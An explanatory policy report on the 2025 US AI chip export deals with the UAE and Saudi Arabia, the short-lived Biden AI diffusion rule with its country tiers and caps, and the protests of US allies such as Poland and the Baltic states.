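# The 2025 US AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and how they looked to America's treaty allies

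## Background to the end of 2024: chip licences, alliances and the idea of a democratic AI coalition

In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced deals that opened sales of very large numbers of advanced US AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, alongside large Gulf investment pledges. Four months earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had published a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including many US treaty allies. Several major allies, including Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the caps, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before the caps took effect.

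The order of events still raised a question for allied governments in Europe and Asia about how much shared values mattered. Since 2021 US officials had said that democracies should develop advanced technology together and keep it from repressive states. In 2024 the heads of two leading AI companies called for a coalition to do the same with AI. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy. If a country could gain access to chips by investing, the case for a coalition built on shared values looked weaker. How much weaker depends on what that coalition had amounted to before 2025, and on how the US government decided who could buy chips.

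### AI chips and why large numbers matter

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are well-known examples. While an ordinary processor works quickly through a few instructions at a time, an accelerator performs thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. This suits AI models because training one consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers.

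A single chip is far too slow to train a large AI model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and in practice runs at perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 1,600 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 chips running together would need about two months. Companies also need chips to run finished models for their customers.

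GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, released four years earlier, and Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thought another 10,000-fold jump was possible by 2030. A data centre for a training run of that size would hold tens of millions of H100-equivalents (chips counted by the number of H100s that would match their rated computing performance). It would draw 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast assumes that more computing will keep producing better models. Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training over many sites, would weaken the argument for governing AI through chips.

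Few companies can supply such quantities. Belfield counted only one to three firms at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators in use outside China. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of Nvidia's accelerators, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can make.

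### Export licences and country groups

Two of those three companies are foreign, but US export law applies to all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover American goods wherever they are, so a buyer in Malaysia who resells an Nvidia chip to China has to comply with US rules. Under the "foreign direct product rule", they also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. BIS extended this rule to advanced chips in the controls it placed on China in October 2022. TSMC's factories depend on American machinery and software, so a chip can fall under US export law even if it goes from Taiwan to a data centre in Abu Dhabi without passing through the United States.

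An export licence is case-by-case US government permission to ship a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The exporter first finds the item's classification on the Commerce Control List, then checks whether that classification requires a licence for the destination and whether a standing exception waives it. The exporter must also check the buyer, because sales to companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, may require a licence even when sales to other companies in the same country do not. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

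Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a US law firm, wrote that licence reviewers examine the item, the country, the end user, the end use, the risk of diversion and the safeguards against it. Diversion means passing controlled chips, or remote use of them, to a buyer the controls are meant to keep out, chiefly in China. Exporters must disclose what they know in a letter of explanation, and they cannot protect themselves by ignoring information that reaches them in the ordinary course of business.

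BIS sorts destinations into country groups, and a country can be in several at once. Country Group A:5, which consists of most NATO members and other close partners, gets the most favourable treatment. Exporters can use licence exceptions there that are unavailable for most of the world. A:6 is a shorter list with fewer privileges. Group D covers destinations of concern and is divided by type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, a classification that predates the AI boom.

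In October 2023 BIS used these groups to widen its controls on the most powerful AI chips. It required a licence for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6.

### Who is a treaty ally

A treaty ally is a country bound to the United States by a defence treaty. On the usual count these are the members of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and Thailand. (The Rio Treaty of 1947 also covers a number of Latin American states, which the usual count leaves out.)

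Several close partners of the United States are not treaty allies. Israel receives American weapons and military aid, and Singapore lets US ships and aircraft use its bases, but neither has a defence treaty with the United States. The United States ended its treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. It still sells Taiwan arms but has given no binding promise to defend it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both hosted US forces, and in September 2024 President Joe Biden named the UAE a "major defense partner", a status that does not oblige the United States to defend it.

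Alliance and export treatment overlap only in part, as the position at the end of 2024 shows:

| Country | Defence treaty with the US | In Country Group A:5 | Licence needed for the most powerful AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philippines, Thailand | Yes | No | No |
| India, Switzerland | No | Yes | No |
| Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | No | No (A:6) | No |
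| UAE, Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | Yes |

No treaty ally needed a licence for these chips. Thailand and the Philippines needed none because they were not on the lists of concern, but they lacked A:5 privileges. India had those privileges without being a treaty ally, and the UAE would join A:5 in 2026.

### Proposals for a coalition of democracies

A values-based coalition is a group of states that share technology because they are all democracies that respect rights. Between 2021 and 2024, governments and company heads proposed several versions, which differed considerably in what members would share and what a country had to do to belong.

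The Biden administration's first attempt, the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, dealt with surveillance technology. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched it in December 2021 at the Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments that Biden convened, with support from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021), the four founders complained that authoritarian governments were using surveillance tools to censor opponents and track dissidents at home and abroad. They undertook to write a voluntary code for like-minded states on using export controls against the trade in such tools. The White House's *Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative Launched at the Summit for Democracy* (2021) described the initiative as part of a broader aim, "technologies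 anchored by democratic values", and listed related work with the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States).

The code followed in March 2023. Subscribing governments agreed to consider human rights when they review exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses. They also agreed to exchange information on new threats, share good practice and help other states do the same. They did not agree to share the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) lists 24 governments, and the State Department counted Costa Rica as a twenty-fifth. Any participant in the Summit for Democracy could join. Japan, South Korea and Australia did, as did Kosovo and Ecuador. The Philippines, Thailand, the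 UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not on the list.

The code's test concerned how an export might be used, particularly in serious human rights abuses, rather than whether the buyer's country held free elections. Under the code, a licensing officer could refuse spyware to a police force in a democracy and approve hospital computers for a monarchy.

The United States built a more elaborate arrangement with the European Union, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and had ten working groups on subjects from technical standards to investment screening. According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the two sides would deepen their economic relations while "basing policies on shared democratic values". They committed themselves to AI systems that respect human rights,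 and they opposed social scoring, the rating of citizens by the state, which they accused authoritarian governments of piloting for social control.

Two other parts of the Pittsburgh statement bear more directly on chips. The first concerned export controls, many of which governments agree in multilateral regimes such as the 42-country Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, though any government can also impose its own. The two sides recognised the importance of consulting each other before they did so, "where appropriate and feasible", so that controls would be transparent and fair to exporters on both sides. The second was a partnership on semiconductor supply, to be balanced and of equal interest to both. The officials were thinking about the shortages of the pandemic years, the building of factories and how to avoid a subsidy race, and did not discuss how many accelerators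 a European company might buy.

The council used much the same language at its sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) records support for "our common democratic values" and a new dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. It also records that the United States had widened its licence exceptions for EU member states. Countries qualified through EU membership, without any review of their individual democratic records. Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing, US Stresses Enforcement* (2024) noted that this was the last meeting before elections on both sides that could decide whether the council continued.

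Neither scheme made AI chips a benefit of membership. In 2024 the companies that needed the chips introduced a wide public to the idea that democracies should hold and distribute computing power as a bloc. On 25 July Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the *Washington Post*. Its central claim, quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat* (Ma, 2024), was that either the United States and allied nations would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, or states and movements "that don't share our values" would use it to entrench their power, with "no third option".

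Altman wanted a US-led global coalition and named four tasks for it. Three were to protect its models and training data from theft, build far more data centres and power plants, and help create international bodies for AI. He suggested basing these bodies on the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. The remaining task, "commercial diplomacy", is the one that bears on the Gulf. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes his request to the US government for clear export controls and investment rules, including rules on which chips could go into the data centres that countries around the world were "racing to build".

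Membership of Altman's coalition depended on shared values. The quoted passages name China and Russia as opponents, but do not make clear whether an undemocratic partner of the United States, such as a wealthy Gulf monarchy with American bases, could belong. Altman also had a commercial stake in the proposal, since OpenAI depended on the data centres and power stations he was asking the government to promote.

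Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, discussed how such a coalition would work in more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect that AI would favour democracy by default, and some reason to fear the opposite, because it improves propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He argued that democracies would therefore have to act deliberately to gain the upper hand, and called his plan for doing so an "entente strategy".

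Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting advantage, perhaps a temporary one, to gain military superiority, "the stick". It would also offer the benefits of powerful AI, "the carrot", to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the coalition's adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

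The entente has an inner circle of democracies and an outer circle of countries that need only support the coalition's aims. The essay does not say that countries in the outer circle must already be democracies, so a sale to the UAE would not automatically contradict Amodei's scheme. Whether it did would depend on what the UAE gave in return, because Amodei proposed to exchange benefits for help in spreading democracy, not for money. He also did not specify whether "benefits" meant medicines and AI services supplied from democratic countries or the chips themselves, which a recipient could keep using if it later withdrew its support.

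Opposition came quickly from people who were more afraid of an AI race than of China. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that an entente would practically guarantee a Chinese counter-effort, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety to build machines that neither could control. He called this a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes. He proposed instead that the United States and China each adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, then press other countries to follow. His objection is to the coalition's purpose, so it would apply equally if every member were a model democracy. Anthropic has kept to its position. In a later post with two scenarios for 2028, it again made democratic control over the rules of AI depend on an American lead in computing power.

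Access to chips could also depend on how a country regulated AI, whatever its form of government. Belfield proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI (the largest and most capable models). An autocracy with competent inspectors could therefore get chips that were denied to a democracy with lax regulation. Alliances did have a role in a separate proposal by Belfield, for a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models.

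### The Gulf before 2025

In practice, the main US condition for the Gulf states was that they distance themselves from China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had both made AI central to their plans for a post-oil economy, and both had worked closely with Chinese technology firms. *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), attributes those ties partly to American reluctance to work with the Gulf on the most advanced technology. US officials worried that advanced chips would reach China from the Gulf, directly or through third parties.

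They responded with the October 2023 rule, which required exporters to get a licence to send Nvidia's leading chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because both countries were in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6. Israel, also in D:4, was exempt because it was in A:6. The rule allowed for approvals, so ECFR overstates its legal effect in describing it as "effectively barring" shipments to the two Gulf states. But for a company planning a data centre, an approval that may come late or not at all can be nearly as bad as a refusal. ECFR reports that flagship projects were halted or delayed while Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few conditions on their use. ECFR was writing two years later and in favour of closer European cooperation with the Gulf, so its account of Gulf frustration is a sympathetic one.

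Microsoft's investment in G42 showed how a Gulf company could address American concerns about its links to China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would put $1.5 billion into G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which has close ties to the state. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to both the US and UAE governments. G42 had already sold sensitive holdings with links to China to ease American concerns.

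The deal gave G42 a powerful partner and access to American cloud services, but no guaranteed supply of chips. ECFR notes that the company received assurances about supply only later, from the Trump administration. Still, the Biden administration had supported a close partnership between an American company and a state-linked firm from a monarchy. The conditions covered Chinese holdings and the security of the technology, but did not include political reform in the UAE.

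In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 extended their partnership beyond the Gulf, announcing a $1 billion plan for Kenya that included a green data centre, cloud services and AI research in local languages. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley wrote in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, published that November, that the project showed both the promise and the danger of working with Gulf companies. American technology could reach new markets through them, but it could also leak. They added that if the US government protected its technology too strictly, it might drive Gulf buyers to its adversaries. They set out export options ranging from permissive to restrictive, and the government had not yet chosen among them when Trump won his second term.

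### Had US policy ever followed values?

One objection to the idea of a values-based coalition is that the United States had never sold technology or weapons on that basis. Saudi Arabia was for many years the largest foreign buyer of American arms. Biden suspended sales of offensive weapons to the kingdom in 2021 over the war in Yemen, and his administration lifted the suspension in August 2024, although the Saudi form of government had not changed. The chip controls were likewise based on the risk of diversion to China and on country lists drawn up for other purposes, and G42 improved its position by selling Chinese assets. On this view, the 2025 deals could hardly have betrayed a values-based policy, because the earlier decisions had not followed one.

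Human rights had a place in US export law, and that place grew under presidents of both parties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces it to a September 2000 rule that required licensing officers to consider a government's human rights record before approving exports of police equipment such as restraints and fingerprinting powder. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for covert listening devices to every destination, including Canada. Congress wrote "the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" into the purposes of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2020, during Trump's first term, BIS extended human rights review from police equipment to almost all licence applications. An application to send AI chips to the UAE in 2024 would have come under that review.

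The US government also applied the standard to some companies from friendly countries. In November 2021 it placed two Israeli firms, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List for supplying spyware that foreign governments had used against journalists, activists and officials. At the same time, it listed a Singaporean company, COSEINC, for trafficking in hacking tools.

This shows that values counted for something, but it falls well short of showing that they decided who could buy. The law directs officials to weigh human rights among other factors, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the normal policy as favourable where there is no civil disorder or rights concern. The firm also doubted that the 2023 code would change much, and thought it arguably served more to remind American exporters of existing policy. The blacklisted firms made spyware and hacking tools, whose link to abuse is unusually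 direct. The risk of abuse is much harder to assess for a general-purpose chip, because the same data centre can run a hospital's software one week and a censor's the next.

Amodei was proposing what democracies ought to do with a technology he expected to be decisive, so a history of exceptions does not refute his argument. He also acknowledged earlier mistakes, among them the belief of US policymakers that trade would make China more liberal. But the exceptions do bear on what allied governments could reasonably have counted on. At the end of 2024 they had a non-binding code on human rights, favourable export treatment that BIS could amend by regulation and, in the EU's case, a qualified undertaking to consult. None of these gave an ally a right to buy American chips, or to buy them ahead of a richer customer.

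## January to May 2025: the rule that would have capped chip sales to many allies

At the end of 2024, no treaty ally needed a licence to import the most powerful US AI chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which would have required one for most of them. The rule required a licence for every destination, exempted 18 partner countries, and limited how many chips each of about 120 others, including 21 treaty allies, could import up to the end of 2027.

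The caps never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an "interim final rule", which meant it had legal force from 13 January while BIS was still collecting comments. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Trump took office in the meantime, and his administration abandoned the rule two days before the deadline.

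### How the rule would have worked

Earlier US controls had restricted even small numbers of chips going to a few countries of concern, while the diffusion rule covered large numbers going to any country. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS wanted companies to build the largest chip clusters where the risk of diversion was low, though it saw some risk everywhere, even in "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system".

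The licence requirement was worldwide, but its effect depended on a country's tier. A buyer in a top-tier country could skip the licence by signing a one-off certificate. It had to promise not to pass the chips to a company from outside the tier or rent such a company enough computing power to train a frontier model. The buyer's ultimate parent company also had to be from a top-tier country, so the Berlin subsidiary of a Polish company would have needed a licence.

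The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, all of which remained under existing strict controls. All other countries were in the middle tier, where BIS would normally approve applications until the chips it had licensed for a country reached the country cap. After that, it would refuse further applications.

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the cap allowed about 50,000 of them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the figure at 49,901 and the cost of about 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion.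 The cap covered all of 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. Any one buyer could import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence if it bought directly from the exporter. The Polish Institute of International Affairs asked in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) whether the United States could stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place many such orders. The rule treated companies with the same ultimate parent as a single buyer, which would have covered subsidiaries but not shell companies with nominally separate owners.

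Data-centre operators could get many more chips by applying for standing approval as "validated end users". A company from the middle tier could seek approval for one country at a time, with an allowance that rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. BIS set these allowances to lag about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowances were in addition to the country cap of 50,000, and several approved operators could work in the same country. Three of them could together have held nearly a million H100-equivalents in one country by 2027, so a country's total could far exceed the cap.

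The conditions for approval were demanding, however. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, required operators to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment, report their chip holdings twice a year, and keep server rooms windowless. Operators also had to show a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so, and ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or "repression of democracy". These tests applied to the operator, while the standard country cap was the same for democracies and autocracies.

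Cloud companies from top-tier countries could apply for a single approval covering almost every country outside the bottom tier. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

A middle-tier government could double its country's cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. According to Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, the White House wanted such governments to align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with its own.

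| Allowance | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap | All licensed buyers in a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Doubled cap | The same buyers, after a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | One company in one country | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
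| Approved national operator, end of 2026 | One company in one country | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not restrict the use of models over the internet, so a company in Warsaw could have kept using an American model that ran in Frankfurt or Virginia. The cap limited how much computing power a country could have within its borders.

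### The 18 partners and the allies outside

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the United States and the 18 partners. Twelve of the partners are among NATO's 31 members other than the United States. The remaining 19 members were in the middle tier.

| | Top tier | Middle tier |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom | Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Turkey |
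| Other treaty allies | Australia, Japan, South Korea | The Philippines, Thailand |
| No US defence commitment by treaty | Ireland, New Zealand, Taiwan | India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many others |

The top tier therefore did not match America's alliances. It included Taiwan, neutral Ireland and New Zealand, but left out 21 of America's 36 treaty allies. The United States had suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in 1986, after a dispute over visits by nuclear ships. BIS also chose not to use its existing list of favoured destinations, Country Group A:5, which included Poland and the Baltic states.

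The rule would have changed less for the Gulf states than for Poland, which would have gone from no limit to the same limit as the UAE. The UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed licences for these chips. CSIS expected the UAE to appreciate the added clarity and thought its operators were well placed to win approval, because the country had spent months negotiating over the partnership between Microsoft and G42.

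BIS said it chose the top-tier countries because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and because each had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. When explaining the controls on model weights in the same document, BIS described the ecosystem as one that encourages economically beneficial uses. BIS did not explain in either passage why a particular country did or did not qualify. AmCham Poland (2025), the American chamber of commerce in Warsaw, complained of "very vague criteria", and PISM found the classification unclear.

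CSIS suspected that the United States had a second, unofficial criterion. It wanted partners whose export enforcement matched its own, CSIS thought, and regarded some loyal allies in eastern Europe as diversion risks. This is possible, because EU member states issue licences and police exports themselves, and some do it better than others. But all 27 members share the EU's list of controlled dual-use goods, so a gap in that list could not explain why Germany was in the top tier and Poland was not.

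In May 2025 the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that EU member states were working together to control exports of the Nvidia processors needed for AI, partly to build trust with the United States. They had agreed on a joint political declaration, which Latvia's foreign minister was to sign on 22 May. By then the US government had dropped the rule that prompted this work.

### Protests from Brussels, Warsaw and the Baltic capitals

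The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration. In a joint statement, they argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. They wrote that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

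The rule divided the EU's single market, with ten members in the top tier and 17 outside it. Members of the European Parliament put an oral question to the Commission and debated the matter on 11 February. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), they thought the tiers challenged the functioning of the single market and put the EU's common approach to AI at risk. The procedure did not provide for a resolution, so the debate produced no formal demand.

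Some of the sharpest protests came from Poland. On 15 January, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said that the United States had not informed Poland of the decision, which he called "incomprehensible". He complained that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The week before, he had told parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories".

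The same day, Jakub Wiśniewski, a deputy foreign minister, raised the matter with the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski. The United States promised further technical and political consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025). Poland then took its case to the new administration. Gawkowski spoke to Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Erling reported for Reuters. In March, Dariusz Standerski, one of Gawkowski's deputies, said Poland had "a big chance" of reaching the top tier.

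Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said on 16 January that someone in the US administration had "decided to divide Europe into two". The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025) quotes him describing Poland and the Baltic states as NATO's biggest contributors. These countries were among the alliance's highest spenders on defence as a share of GDP. His foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful", according to AFP's *Estonia, Lithuania slam US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025).

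Lithuania's economy minister, Lukas Savickas, wondered what his country had done wrong. He told the public broadcaster LRT that he would ask the US ambassador and that Lithuania should fix anything it could (*US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls*, 2025). Lithuania had some reason to be surprised, because it had faced Chinese trade retaliation since 2021 over its relations with Taiwan. The three Baltic foreign ministers then issued a joint statement, reported on 17 January in The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025). It was milder than their individual comments, warning of artificial divisions in the single market and offering to work with both the Commission and the United States.

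These governments based their complaints more on loyalty, defence spending and the single market than on democracy. The appeal to shared values came from a European technology industry association, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which told BIS in its consultation reply on 12 May that the EU and the United States could win the technology race only together, "as like-minded democracies". BIS announced the end of the rule the next day.

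Other observers focused on what the United States could get in exchange for moving a country to a higher tier. The day after the announcement, Meyer (2025) argued in *Biden's AI chip export restrictions give Trump a powerful weapon*, published in *Fortune*, that Biden had given Trump more leverage in the fight against European technology regulation. Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel made a friendlier proposal in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. If Trump kept the rule, they wrote, he should use the Munich Security Conference in February to promote Poland and the Baltic states to the top tier.

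Chavez and Eitel argued partly that the four countries could be trusted, because they belonged to the main export control systems and had committed themselves to preventing diversion. If the United States doubted the countries' security, they argued, it should say so publicly and state the standard they had to meet. Chavez and Eitel also listed what Trump could gain, including higher allied defence spending, partners in his dispute with the EU over its technology rules, and protection for American companies' investments. Months before the Gulf deals, then, supporters of the excluded allies were already recommending that the United States use better access to chips as leverage.

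In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to relax the controls for allies and other customers alike, and warned that the countries in the middle tier might otherwise turn to China. Polish Radio's *Microsoft urges U.S. to ease AI chip export restrictions for Poland* (2025) lists countries he wanted to help, including Poland, Greece, Switzerland and Israel, as well as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

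### How much would the cap have hurt?

The rule would have made little difference in the short run to the allies who complained most. PISM estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, mainly in universities and research centres, which was a tenth of its cap even before any doubling of the cap. Standerski protested against the rule but conceded that it would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026. After the US moved to scrap the rule, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said the quota was five times what Poland needed, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

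Lithuanian importers of AI chips told Deveikis (2025), a reporter for LRT, that the controls would not affect them. Antonia Hmaidi and Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, took a similar view of the EU as a whole in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*. They thought the quotas were high enough to matter little at first, but that the United States had caused bad feeling in many European capitals by imposing them unilaterally.

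Fifty thousand H100s working together could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 12 days, based on Belfield's estimate of its size. In practice, a country's universities and companies would have divided its chips among many uses, but few of the excluded allies had close to that many chips or firm plans to buy them.

The long-term case against the cap was stronger, because leading models need more computing power every year and the limit did not rise with them. PISM expected the allowance to become too small for Polish companies to create leading models, which would have left Poland importing them. CSIS calculated that an allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. On their own, these figures exaggerate the loss, because the cap limited total performance and 13,000 GB300s can do the work of 50,000 H100s.

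Investment was a more immediate worry. A data centre takes years to build and many more to pay for itself, and BIS had not said what the limits would be after 2027. *Computer scientists*, an article from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR News, reported concern that investors would avoid middle-tier countries. Jaan Raik of Tallinn University of Technology said the rule would halt Estonia's digital development, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that Estonia would not reach its quota any time soon. The fear of losing projects to neighbours was more plausible. Hmaidi and Chang suggested that a cloud provider with Austrian customers might put its data centre in Germany to avoid needing a permit. That would have worked for a German or American provider but not an Austrian one, because the exemption depended on the parent company's home country as well as the data centre's location.

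Countries that were not treaty allies would have lost the most. CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and the American company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, probably more than the 7% limit would allow. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was to lease a large part of the new Malaysian capacity, which would have given it the kind of remote access that the rule aimed to prevent. CSIS also named India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the countries whose AI plans depended on more computing power.

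For Poland and the Baltic states, the rule was mainly an insult to their status, though it also had a real but distant cost. CSIS thought the United States would be wrong to dismiss such feelings. It argued that telling countries they were never going to lead in AI is quite different from telling them "you are not allowed to try". It expected some middle-tier countries to respond by relying less on the United States, perhaps by building a more modest set of AI technologies together or by turning to open models, many of them Chinese. That prediction went untested because the rule lasted only four months and never bound anyone. But the allies did learn that the United States could rank them without consulting them or explaining why. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* says Poland never got a clear answer from the Biden administration about its place on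 the list.

### The rule that stayed on the books

On 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the trip that produced the Gulf chip deals, the Commerce Department said it was rescinding the rule. Hmaidi and Chang had expected him to keep it, since he had reversed other Biden policies on AI but not this one, and it suited his "America first" approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) first objected to the burden on American companies. It then raised the allies' own complaint, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

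The decision pleased the governments that had protested, and a Commission spokesperson welcomed it. Sikorski said he had discussed the matter with Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and was glad that Rubio had taken Poland's arguments into account. Some Polish politicians credited Karol Nawrocki, a candidate in that month's presidential election who had recently met Trump, but the Washington correspondent quoted in Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) dismissed the claim. The decision applied to every middle-tier country at once, so it is not evidence that any one ally had persuaded the administration.

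The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and would later issue a replacement. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that BIS had given no timetable for either and had not indicated what the replacement would contain. The list of 18 partners was still in the regulations more than two months later, according to a copy checked on 28 July, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). The space below the list for countries that had agreed to a doubled cap was empty.

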